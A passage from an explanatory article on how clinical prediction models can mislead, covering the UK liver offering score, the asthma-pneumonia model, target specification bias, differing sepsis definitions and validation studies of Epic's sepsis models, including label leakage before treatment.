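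The evidence on deaths is unclear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. It was 10% to 11% in the years before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. Some years were clearly better, but at least one was no better, and the pandemic fell in the middle of this period. The service also moved from regional to national sharing when it introduced the score, so Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the score may not account for all of any improvement.

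A formal review produced draft recommendations in September 2025, and the charity PSC Support reported several of them that month in a statement, *NLOS*. The review proposed a need-based score that would include quality of life, although it found few validated ways to measure this. It also proposed that the new scheme not use age as an "unadjusted variable" and that patients be able to appeal. In late 2025, statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant were still evaluating and implementing changes, and the policy that took effect that October still described the scheme as based on benefit.

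Removing age alone would not fix the problem with the five-year horizon. The score would still ignore any years gained after the fifth, and any other input that predicts longer survival without a transplant would still count against a patient. A score based openly on need avoids this problem but gives up the aim of maximising years gained. Because the present score already mostly measures need, the change may be smaller in practice than it sounds.

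### The model that rated asthma as protective

The liver score at least specifies the two treatments it compares, but many clinical models predict an outcome without specifying what care the patient will receive.

The standard example is a pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues described in a 2015 paper. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) retells the case. In 1995, Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on models to help doctors decide whether to admit pneumonia patients to hospital or treat them as outpatients. The label was death, and his neural network predicted it well, with an AUROC of 0.86. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

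Doctors said the likely reason was that they knew asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept many of them alive. The pattern in the data was real, but the treatment had caused it. A hospital that used the model to decide on admissions could have sent asthma patients home without the care that had made them look safe. The researchers caught the problem before anyone used the model on patients.

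Some invented numbers show how the reversal works. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 similar patients without it. Doctors sent 900 of the asthma patients to intensive care, where 45 died, and kept the other 100 on an ordinary ward, where 15 died. They treated all the patients without asthma on the ward, where 100 died. A model trained on these records learns a 6% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for patients without. Among patients treated on the ward, the risk was 15% with asthma and 10% without.

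More records from the same hospital would only reinforce the model's 6% estimate, because the doctors there would go on treating asthma patients the same way. Tal notes that a different measure of accuracy wouldn't expose the error either. Narayanan and colleagues describe the case as a textbook argument for models that people can read. Readability helped here, but the liver score also uses readable regression models, and its cancer anomaly went unnoticed for years.

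### Target specification bias

Tal calls this kind of error target specification bias, a mismatch between the outcome as decision-makers define it and as the labels record it. The labels in the pneumonia data correctly recorded deaths, which the doctors were interested in, rather than a different kind of quantity, as when cost is used as a proxy for illness. But the doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone received the same care, and the labels recorded who died under the care they actually got.

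The difference is easier to see in the notation of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Let X be what doctors know about a patient before treatment, T the treatment the patient receives, and Y the outcome, with Y = 1 if the patient dies. Y(t) is the outcome the patient would have under treatment t, whether or not the patient received it.

What a model learns from the labels: P(Y = 1 | X = x)

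What the decision requires: P(Y(t) = 1 | X = x)

The first is the risk among past patients with features x, averaged over the treatments they received. The second is the risk if all such patients received t. The two are equal if every past patient with those features received t, or if those who received something else would have died at the same rate under t. Neither condition held for asthma patients, because most of them received intensive care, which probably saved some of them.

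A hospital that wants to know how many pneumonia patients will die next winter, so that it can plan staffing, should predict deaths under its usual care. That prediction becomes a problem when the hospital also uses it to decide who gets that care.

A risk under equal care may still not be enough to decide on admission. Doctors need to compare the patient's risks under at least two treatments, such as P(Y(home) = 1 | X = x) and P(Y(hospital) = 1 | X = x). A patient with a high risk at home might have an equally high risk in hospital, in which case admission would not lower it. Tal says that physicians may need several such predictions. The liver score is also based on this kind of comparison, since it subtracts one predicted outcome from another.

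Diagnosis can have the same problem. Tal gives the example of skin cancer, which American doctors typically diagnose at a later stage in Black patients. A model trained on biopsy results learns to predict who gets diagnosed under that unequal practice, but a doctor deciding whether to refer a patient wants to know what a prompt and accurate test would find.

Tal argues that correcting this bias can improve both accuracy and fairness, which researchers often present as a trade-off. In the pneumonia case, giving asthma patients priority would bring the predictions closer to what doctors wanted to know and direct care to those who needed it. The argument works if people agree on what to hold equal, but they may not. Tal's example of a useless comparison is allocating resources to children with asthma according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults. Tal acknowledges that patients,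 doctors, insurers and administrators may define the same target differently, and recommends consulting all of them.

### Estimating what nobody observed

No record contains Y(t) for a patient who received a treatment other than t. If an asthma patient went to intensive care and survived, nobody can know whether that patient would have survived on the ward. Researchers can only estimate how a group of similar patients would have fared there, and even that requires assumptions.

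In the invented hospital, the simplest estimate of the ward risk for asthma patients is 15%, the share of those on the ward who died. This is correct only if the 100 patients on the ward were as ill as the 900 in intensive care. Doctors more likely kept the mildest cases on the ward. If 25% of the other 900 would have died on the ward, the ward risk for the whole group would be 24%.

Causal methods can adjust for such differences if the records contain whatever guided the doctors' choice, such as oxygen levels or breathing rate. They cannot adjust for something a doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down, though researchers can calculate how much the answer would change if such a factor existed. The methods also need some patients of each kind to have received each treatment. If the hospital had sent all 1,000 asthma patients to intensive care, its records would contain no direct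 evidence of how they fare on a ward, and any estimate would have to come from other patients or from medical knowledge.

A randomised trial would prevent the unrecorded reasons from affecting who got which treatment, because chance would decide. But it would mean withholding intensive care from asthma patients who doctors believe need it, which Tal gives as an example of an intervention that may be unethical. Even a perfect trial gives only average risks for groups of patients, so it cannot show what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment.

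Tal takes a more hopeful view, drawn from metrology, the science of measurement. Physicists define the second by a caesium atom free from all outside disturbance, a condition no laboratory can achieve. They vary the density of the atoms in a clock, predict how it would run at zero density, and report the remaining uncertainty. Tal wants developers to report a clinical model's accuracy in the same way, against the outcome under stated conditions and with a margin of error. That would be more honest than reporting an AUROC alone. But hospitals can't vary conditions at will or predict the effects from a precise theory, as physicists can, so the margins for clinical models would often be wide. Tal says methods for reporting such information in machine learning are still "in their infancy".

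The liver score also depends on an outcome nobody can observe, which is how long a patient who received a transplant would have lived without one. Under the old regional system, centres chose patients by estimated need, so the sickest tended to receive transplants and leave the waiting-list records early. Unless the models fully captured how sick these patients were, they would overestimate survival without a transplant for the groups that doctors treated fastest. The national scheme shifted livers from younger patients to older ones, which suggests that younger patients had fared better under the old system. Some of their 861 predicted days may therefore reflect how quickly doctors used to give them transplants, and a longer time horizon would not correct that.

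## Defining the disease: one sepsis alert under several definitions

For many illnesses, someone has to decide what counts as a case before developers can label any records, whereas hospitals rarely disagree about whether a patient has died. The choice of definition matters for sepsis, because researchers got different results when they tested the same commercial alert against several definitions of the disease.

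Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects more than 1.7 million adults a year in the United States and contributes to 270,000 deaths, according to the CDC's *Hospital Toolkit for Adult Sepsis Surveillance*. Early treatment improves the odds of survival, so hospitals want software that can warn them of it.

No single test can determine whether a patient has sepsis. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) reports the conclusions of 19 specialists who set out to redefine the condition. Doctors infer sepsis from a combination of signs in a patient who seems to have an infection, but injuries or an inflamed pancreas can cause a similar response in the body. Doctors seldom have laboratory proof of infection when they start treatment, and even completed cultures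 reveal a microbe in only 30% to 40% of cases.

The specialists distinguished between a definition, which describes what sepsis is, and clinical criteria, which hospitals can measure. The definition corresponds to the target and the criteria to the label. The specialists acknowledged that no current measurement captures the harmful response central to their definition, so any sepsis label is a proxy.

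### Three ways to draw the boundary

Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, a patient has sepsis if clinicians suspect an infection and the patient's SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score rises by at least 2 points. SOFA grades the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys each from 0 to 4. In hospital records, a suspected infection usually means clinicians took a sample for culture and gave antibiotics around the same time.

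To set the boundary at 2 points, the specialists had to judge how high a risk of death made a condition "life-threatening", which patient records alone could not settle. In the records they used, covering 148,907 patients with suspected infection in Pennsylvania, those with a SOFA score of 2 or more had roughly a 10% chance of dying in hospital. Singer and colleagues point out that this is higher than the 8.1% for a type of heart attack widely regarded as life-threatening.

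Sepsis-3 replaced a 1991 definition that counted an infection as sepsis if the patient had at least two of four signs of inflammation, known as SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome): an abnormal temperature, a fast heartbeat, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. The specialists unanimously judged this unhelpful. Many hospital patients show two of the signs without ever having an infection. In Australia and New Zealand, one in eight intensive care patients with an infection and new organ failure showed fewer than two.

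Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers older Americans, still uses the SIRS signs in a quality measure called SEP-1. The *Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures* classes SEP-1 as a process measure because it checks whether patients received specified tests and antibiotics within three hours and further care within six. The measure covers patients with severe sepsis, who must have a suspected infection, at least two SIRS signs and evidence of a failing organ, such as a blood lactate above 2, according to EB Medicine, a medical education publisher. A note of a possible infection meets the infection requirement even if nobody has diagnosed one, according to guidance for hospitals from the Quality Reporting Center.

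The CDC wrote its own definition, the Adult Sepsis Event, to count cases consistently for public health. It requires a sustained course of antibiotics as well as organ failure, which should exclude many patients whose doctors only briefly suspected an infection. According to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Sepsis-3 catches more real infections than the CDC definition but also includes more patients who have none. The CDC definition is now the basis for a proposed national measure of hospital deaths, a use with higher stakes for hospitals than counting cases.

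| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | CDC Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Clinical research and model development | Checking whether hospitals treat sepsis promptly | Counting cases for public health |
| Evidence of infection | Culture and antibiotics close together | Note of a suspected infection | Culture and sustained antibiotics |
| Evidence of severity | SOFA score up by at least 2 points | Two SIRS signs and a failing organ | A failing organ |

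Two invented patients show how the definitions can disagree. One has pneumonia but a normal temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white cell count. The patient's platelet count is 140 and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is 1.5. These two results each add one SOFA point, so the patient has sepsis under Sepsis-3 if doctors take a culture and give antibiotics. SEP-1 excludes the patient because there are no SIRS signs and the two results are too mild to count as organ failure.

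The other patient has a kidney infection, a temperature of 38.6 degrees, a pulse of 110 and a lactate of 2.4, with otherwise normal findings. This patient qualifies under SEP-1 but not under Sepsis-3, because SOFA does not include lactate. If doctors stop both patients' antibiotics after a day, neither meets the CDC definition.

### The first Epic model and its billing-code label

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software used by many American hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

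Karandeep Singh, a researcher at the University of Michigan, explained in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (Malcom) that Epic counted patients as having sepsis if their hospitals had billed for it, and set the start of the illness at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing practices vary between hospitals and between departments. Singer and colleagues list better-paid codes among the likely reasons reported sepsis has increased in some countries, so a change in payment rules could alter a label based on billing even if patients' health stayed the same.

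In 2021, Singh and other Michigan researchers published an independent test of the model on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays. Their label combined the CDC criteria with a rule that required a sepsis billing code, two SIRS signs and a failing organ within six hours. Of the stays, 2,552 met this definition of sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709). About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

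*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic disputed the findings, objecting that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. Epic also noted that the alert would probably have picked up 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers saw the same 183 patients, 7% of all sepsis cases, as evidence that the model added little to ordinary care.

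The complaint about the threshold is fair for the false alarms, but it cannot explain the low AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. The definition of sepsis is a more plausible explanation. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated and told Malcom, "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." The Michigan team also excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened, which lowered the AUROC.

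Other hospitals' results suggest that the label accounts for some of the gap. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues that tested the same model against a definition based on diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. That study took place at a different hospital, whose patients may also have been easier to classify.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 sets of results from three studies, including the 2021 Michigan study, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even the highest was below Epic's range. At least two of the three studies used labels based on the CDC and Medicare criteria. Nine of the 11 results came from a single study and still differed widely, so performance also depends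 on the hospital.

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022 with Sepsis-3 as its label. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that sepsis has no universally accepted definition and that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. That may well be true, but Sepsis-3 was two years old when Epic released that model in 2018. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first model in August 2025.

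### Version 2 under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. They trained it on about 250,000 of the group's past encounters, using the Sepsis-3 label. They then ran a silent evaluation, in which the model scored live patients but clinicians did not see the scores. The evaluation covered 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024, including emergency visits that ended with the patient going home.

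The researchers compared the same scores with all three definitions. For SEP-1, they used a version that a computer can apply, which differs somewhat from Medicare's official measure. The table includes AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), which summarises the PPV across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of encounters with sepsis, so the table also shows how many times higher the model's AUPRC was.

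| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | CDC definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Share of these patients who died in hospital | 14.2% | 21.9% | 18.7% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AUPRC compared with guessing | about 8 times | about 13 times | about 6 times |
| AUROC among patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

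More than twice as many encounters counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3 as under SEP-1. The gap was wider among patients who left the emergency department without being admitted to the same hospital. Of these, 374 had sepsis under Sepsis-3, 44 under SEP-1 and 6 under the CDC definition.

The best result depends on the measure. The paper's summary gives Sepsis-3 as the definition on which the model performed best, which is true of AUPRC but not of AUROC, where SEP-1 came out ahead. The two measures disagree partly because PPV depends on how common the condition is:

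PPV = (sensitivity × incidence) ÷ (sensitivity × incidence + false-positive rate × (1 − incidence))

At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 82.4% of encounters with sepsis under Sepsis-3 (its sensitivity) and 19.3% of those without it (its false-positive rate). With an incidence of 2.9% of encounters, this gives a positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged encounters that have sepsis, of 11.4%. If the incidence were 1.2%, as under SEP-1, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would give a PPV of about 5%. A broader definition therefore makes alerts look more accurate even if the model is no better at distinguishing encounters with sepsis from those without.

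Incidence cannot explain the model's weak results on the CDC definition, which covers more patients than SEP-1 but yields a lower AUPRC. The model did worse on this definition by every measure in the table. It also gave less warning, with a median of 1.4 hours before the definition was met, compared with 3.4 hours for Sepsis-3 and 4.5 for SEP-1.

A model trained on Sepsis-3 had a higher AUROC on SEP-1 than on Sepsis-3. One likely reason is that SEP-1 selects sicker patients, who are easier to tell apart from the people who go home from the emergency department, a group that made up 68% of all encounters. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was at least 0.10 lower under every definition.

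A hospital could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same scores on the same patients. The relevant figure depends on what the hospital wants from the alert. SEP-1 is the obvious choice if it wants to do better on Medicare's measure, but a doctor may care more about finding every patient whose organs are starting to fail. The model isn't accurate enough to act on by itself under any of the three definitions, since its PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

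### Both versions on the same patients

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions directly in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Wong and a coauthor, Singh, had also worked on the 2021 study. The 2026 study covered 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, of which 7,401 involved sepsis under Sepsis-3. Each system had tuned version 2 on its own past patients. The PPVs below are for the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each system.

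| Health system | AUROC of version 2 | PPV | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 35 |

Version 1, scored on the same encounters, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold, as measured by Sepsis-3. It also still performed reasonably well when the researchers considered only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

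As with the deterioration scores described earlier, the result depends on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, also tested version 2 against Sepsis-3 on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately.

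It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new label, because Epic changed several things at once. Version 1 used a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, while version 2 combines many decision trees and can capture more complicated patterns. Version 2 was also tuned at each site, and Wong and colleagues could not test it without tuning. They suspect that both the label and the use of antibiotics as an input hurt version 1's performance.

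The comparison also favours version 2 because it was trained and tested on the same definition, whereas version 1 was trained to predict billing codes. A fairer test of the label would be to train one algorithm twice on the same records, once with each label, and compare both models with doctors' review of the cases. Obermeyer and colleagues did something similar for cost and illness. Neither Wong's study nor Dutta's included such an experiment.

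In Dutta's results, version 2 also performed well on SEP-1, which offers some reassurance that it has learned more than the quirks of Sepsis-3. But comparing its AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.85 on the other definitions with version 1's 0.63 in the 2021 study would be misleading, because that study included only patients admitted to hospital. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, version 2's AUROC was 0.84 on SEP-1 and only 0.69 on the CDC definition.

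Like the label it replaced, Sepsis-3 also has the weakness of depending on clinicians to notice the illness. Singh had objected that Epic trained version 1 to find sepsis that clinicians had recognised, although they sometimes miss it. The computed version of Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, which clinicians order only if they suspect an infection. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their label leaves out patients with sepsis who never received treatment. If version 2 correctly flags such a patient and nobody responds, the evaluation counts the alert as a false alarm.

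The reverse can also happen. During the study, staff saw alerts from version 2 but not from version 1. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for someone with mild organ trouble, that patient could then count as a sepsis case and make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates at the four systems did not change noticeably after version 2 was introduced, so Wong and colleagues think the effect was small.

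Hospitals that choose Sepsis-3 must still decide when to count an infection as suspected. Singer and colleagues suggest doing so if antibiotics follow a culture within 72 hours, or a culture follows antibiotics within 24 hours. Wong and colleagues require at least two doses of antibiotics. Their description also reverses the time window, with antibiotics up to 72 hours before the culture or 24 hours after it. This may just be a writing error, but a programmer who followed it literally would label some patients differently.

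### When a model rebuilds its own label

A model can also score well against a definition simply by learning the definition itself. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) show in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* how this happens when the measurements that determine the label are also among the model's inputs.

The liver part of SOFA is the simplest case because it depends only on bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. A level up to 1.2 scores 0, a level up to 1.9 scores 1, and so on up to 4 points. A model that receives bilirubin can predict the liver score by learning only these cut-offs. It will look nearly perfect in testing, but a hospital could get the same answer from the published table. The model may also be useless for a patient whose bilirubin nobody has measured, because it could fit its training data without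 using any other input.

Hagmann and colleagues call such inputs "defining features" and offer a two-step procedure for finding them. It uses a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds the results together:

prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each x is an input, such as bilirubin, and each f is a curve fitted to the data. For some kinds of label, the sum then passes through a further function. The fit is a percentage, where 0% means the model does no better than always predicting the average and 100% means it reproduces the labels exactly.

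1. Take the inputs most strongly correlated with the label and fit a model to each combination of them. Look for the simplest combination with a fit close to 100%.
2. Add the remaining inputs to that model. If their curves become flat, they contribute nothing once the model has the inputs from step 1, which are therefore defining features.

The second step separates defining features from good predictors. Other inputs can add information to a good predictor, but not to a defining feature.

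The researchers tried this on data from 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim, Germany.

| Label | Defining features found | Fit with them | Fit without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver SOFA score | Bilirubin | 100% | 26% |
| Kidney SOFA score | Creatinine and urine output | 95% | 25% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 98% | 6% |

The Sepsis-3 result is surprising because the procedure did not pick out SOFA, even though the definition also requires a SOFA score of at least 2. The reason is that nearly everyone in this intensive care unit had failing organs. Of 28,122 observations with a suspected infection, only 522 had a SOFA score below 2, so the label in effect recorded whether doctors suspected an infection. A model that learned this shortcut would probably raise too many alarms on an ordinary ward, where more patients have an infection without organ failure.

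The procedure also works on a model with secret inner workings, because it can use the model's predictions in place of the labels. Hagmann and colleagues trained a neural network on 43 inputs to predict the liver score, and it was 97% accurate. A curve for bilirubin alone reproduced its predictions with a fit of 99%. When they replaced every bilirubin value with the average, the network predicted a score of 0 almost every time and its accuracy fell to 76%, about what it would get by always predicting 0. This test was harsh because an average value is not the same as a missing one, but a network trained without bilirubin was also only 76% accurate.

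These experiments predicted a label from measurements taken at the same time, whereas a sepsis alert is meant to warn staff hours ahead. Hagmann and colleagues believe the problem carries over, because a patient's results tend to change slowly and developers often fill gaps by repeating the last value. A patient whose creatinine is just below a cut-off now may well cross it by evening. They did not test whether the problem carries over. Even if it does, predicting that a patient is about to meet the definition could still be useful if it gives staff time to act.

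It is unclear how much this affects version 2 of the Epic model. Its inputs include laboratory results and vital signs, which also help determine all three definitions. This overlap may be another reason its AUROC on SEP-1 is high, since the SIRS signs are mostly vital signs. But its results are too far from perfect for it to be merely copying a definition. Using only the model's inputs and scores, a hospital could check how much the overlap matters, but neither Dutta's team nor Wong's reported doing so.

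Hagmann and colleagues suggest two remedies. Developers can keep the measurements that define the label out of the inputs, though for sepsis this would remove some of the most informative facts about a patient. Or they can train a model to forecast those measurements and then apply the definition to the forecasts. A hospital could use the same forecasts of creatinine and blood pressure with any of the three definitions. It would still need to know whether the patient has an infection, and the evidence for that in the records is mostly the doctors' own suspicions.

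## Deciding when the illness begins and what the model may know by then

A sepsis alert is supposed to come early, so anyone testing one needs to know when each patient's illness began as well as which patients had it. Nobody can observe that moment directly, so researchers work out an onset time afterwards by applying a definition of sepsis to the timestamps in the record. They call this time zero. Doctors have often started treatment before time zero, and a model whose inputs include that treatment will seem to have predicted the illness.

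### One patient's morning

Suppose a hospital's alert sounds at a score of 6 or more, and an invented patient has the following morning.

| Time | Event | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | A nurse records a fever and a fast pulse | 3 |
| 9:00 | A doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture and a lactate test | 4 |
| 9:30 | The doctor orders antibiotics | 5 |
| 10:00 | The alert sounds | 8 |
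| 13:00 | A blood test shows failing kidneys, and the patient now meets the definition of sepsis | 15 |

If time zero is the moment the patient meets the full definition, it falls at 13:00. The alert came three hours earlier, so it counts as a success in a standard evaluation. But the doctor had suspected an infection since 9:00, so the staff learned little from the alert.

The antibiotics may have caused part of the jump from 5 to 8. This would be label leakage, which occurs when a model's inputs contain information that exists only because clinicians already suspected or treated the condition. Doctors give antibiotics to patients they think have an infection, so a model can score well by learning that patients on antibiotics often turn out to have sepsis. Orders for cultures and lactate tests can leak the label in the same way. If the evaluation uses only scores from before 9:00, the highest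 is 3 and the patient counts as a missed case.

Researchers place time zero differently even when they all use Sepsis-3. Dutta and colleagues set it at the culture or the antibiotics, which for this patient means 9:00 and makes the alert an hour late. Wong and colleagues set it at the first moment a patient met the criteria, which here is 13:00. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026), a study of intensive care patients in Berlin, set it at the moment the organ failure score rose, provided the rise came between 48 hours before and 24 hours after antibiotics began. That is also 13:00 here, but if a test had shown the kidneys failing at 7:00, this definition would put time zero at 7:00, two hours before anyone suspected an infection.

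### Epic's first model before doctors acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the first Epic model's accuracy came from scores it produced after doctors had acted. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis under a definition combining the CDC and SEP-1 criteria.

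The researchers treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Medicare's quality measure may encourage this by giving hospitals a reason to treat possible sepsis early. For each stay, the researchers took the model's highest score up to a cut-off time, and repeated the test with three different cut-offs. The PPV and sensitivity below are for an alert threshold of 6.

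| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The AUROC of 0.87 is little use to a hospital, because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. Before doctors acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. It flagged only one in five of those who later developed sepsis. Its PPV of 5% is about what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random, since 4.9% of patients had sepsis.

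When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, the AUROC was 0.53. Doctors may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the model was probably benefiting from their suspicion. Counting only scores from before a fluids order gave an AUROC of 0.61, but this cut-off removed few scores because only 29% of sepsis patients had such an order, and it typically came at about time zero.

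Leakage explains only part of the fall, because a model that has to predict earlier also has less data. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the definition. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no access to doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell by 0.15, so the difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much it relied on orders.

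The cause matters less to a hospital than the fact that the model gave no useful warning before doctors acted. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which sepsis patients did not get antibiotics any sooner when the model was used.

### The same check on version 2

Version 2 of Epic's model performed much better when Wong and colleagues repeated the check at four health systems. They moved the cut-off to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The warning times are medians for the sepsis patients the model flagged.

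| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 was met | AUROC before clinicians acted | Warning before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

Version 1 did not perform well in the same test on the same patients, so a change of hospital or definition cannot fully explain the improvement. Version 2 may rely less on antibiotics. Wong and colleagues write that version 2 addressed earlier concerns about Epic's methods, but Dutta and colleagues still list medication administration among its inputs, so it is unclear how much changed.

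The check cannot rule out that version 2's alerts prompted some of the orders that made patients count as sepsis cases. Such alerts would come before the orders, so removing later scores would not expose the problem.

The evaluation also left out some of the earliest cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored version 2's scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count was available, and excluded patients who met the definition during that time. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. In practice, these patients would have had no reliable score before time zero.

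Dutta and colleagues applied Kamran's method in a silent evaluation at Mass General Brigham, where alerts could not influence orders. They concluded that version 2 did not perform significantly worse under any of their three definitions. The detailed results are less reassuring. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but time zero under that definition was already the culture or the antibiotics, so this cut-off could remove very little. The AUROC did fall slightly under SEP-1, the only one of the three definitions whose time zero does not involve cultures or antibiotics.

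Because a lactate order does not set time zero under Sepsis-3, using it as the cutoff is a more demanding test. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They do not mention this drop in their discussion. The AUPRC, which depends on how common sepsis is, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This could happen if the analysis included only patients who had a lactate test. Such patients are sicker, so sepsis would be more common among them, and patients with sepsis would be harder to tell apart from those without it. Some of the fall in AUROC may come from this harder comparison, so it is difficult to say how much comes from leakage. An AUROC of 0.75 is still far better than version 1's 0.47, although the two studies used different patients and definitions.

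### When clinicians would have started treatment

These checks compare the model with what doctors did. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, asked instead what clinicians would recommend. At three medical centres, 153 clinicians read written descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

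This is a problem for any model trained to predict that onset. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026) uses a public dataset from a 2019 competition, in which a sepsis patient's label is negative until six hours before onset and positive from then on. A model that learned these labels perfectly would first raise an alert six hours before onset, about an hour after the surveyed clinicians, on average, wanted to start antibiotics. The confidence interval runs from an alert slightly before the clinicians' average time to one nearly three hours after it. An alert meant to speed up antibiotics could therefore delay them if staff wait for it before treating.

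Developers could move the label earlier, but earlier predictions tend to be less accurate. In a study by Do and colleagues, models generally did worse the further ahead they had to predict.

All eight patients in the survey had sepsis, so it cannot show how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated. A clinician who recommends antibiotics at the first fever will appear to detect sepsis well before these patients meet the Sepsis-3 criteria. Vignettes also contain facts that someone has already selected, and their readers have no other patients to see and will not have to deal with the side effects of an unnecessary drug. The survey also cannot show whether starting antibiotics seven hours earlier would have helped any of these patients.

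Real antibiotic orders at Michigan suggest a smaller typical gap. Among sepsis patients who received antibiotics, the median order came 55 minutes before the patient met the definition of sepsis, though a quarter came more than 11 hours before. The Michigan study used a different definition, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Weissman and colleagues recommend predicting outcomes that match the decisions clinicians make at the bedside. The time doctors started treatment is an obvious new label, but a model trained on it would learn to copy their delays and oversights along with their good judgment.

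### Scoring patients, predictions or a fixed moment

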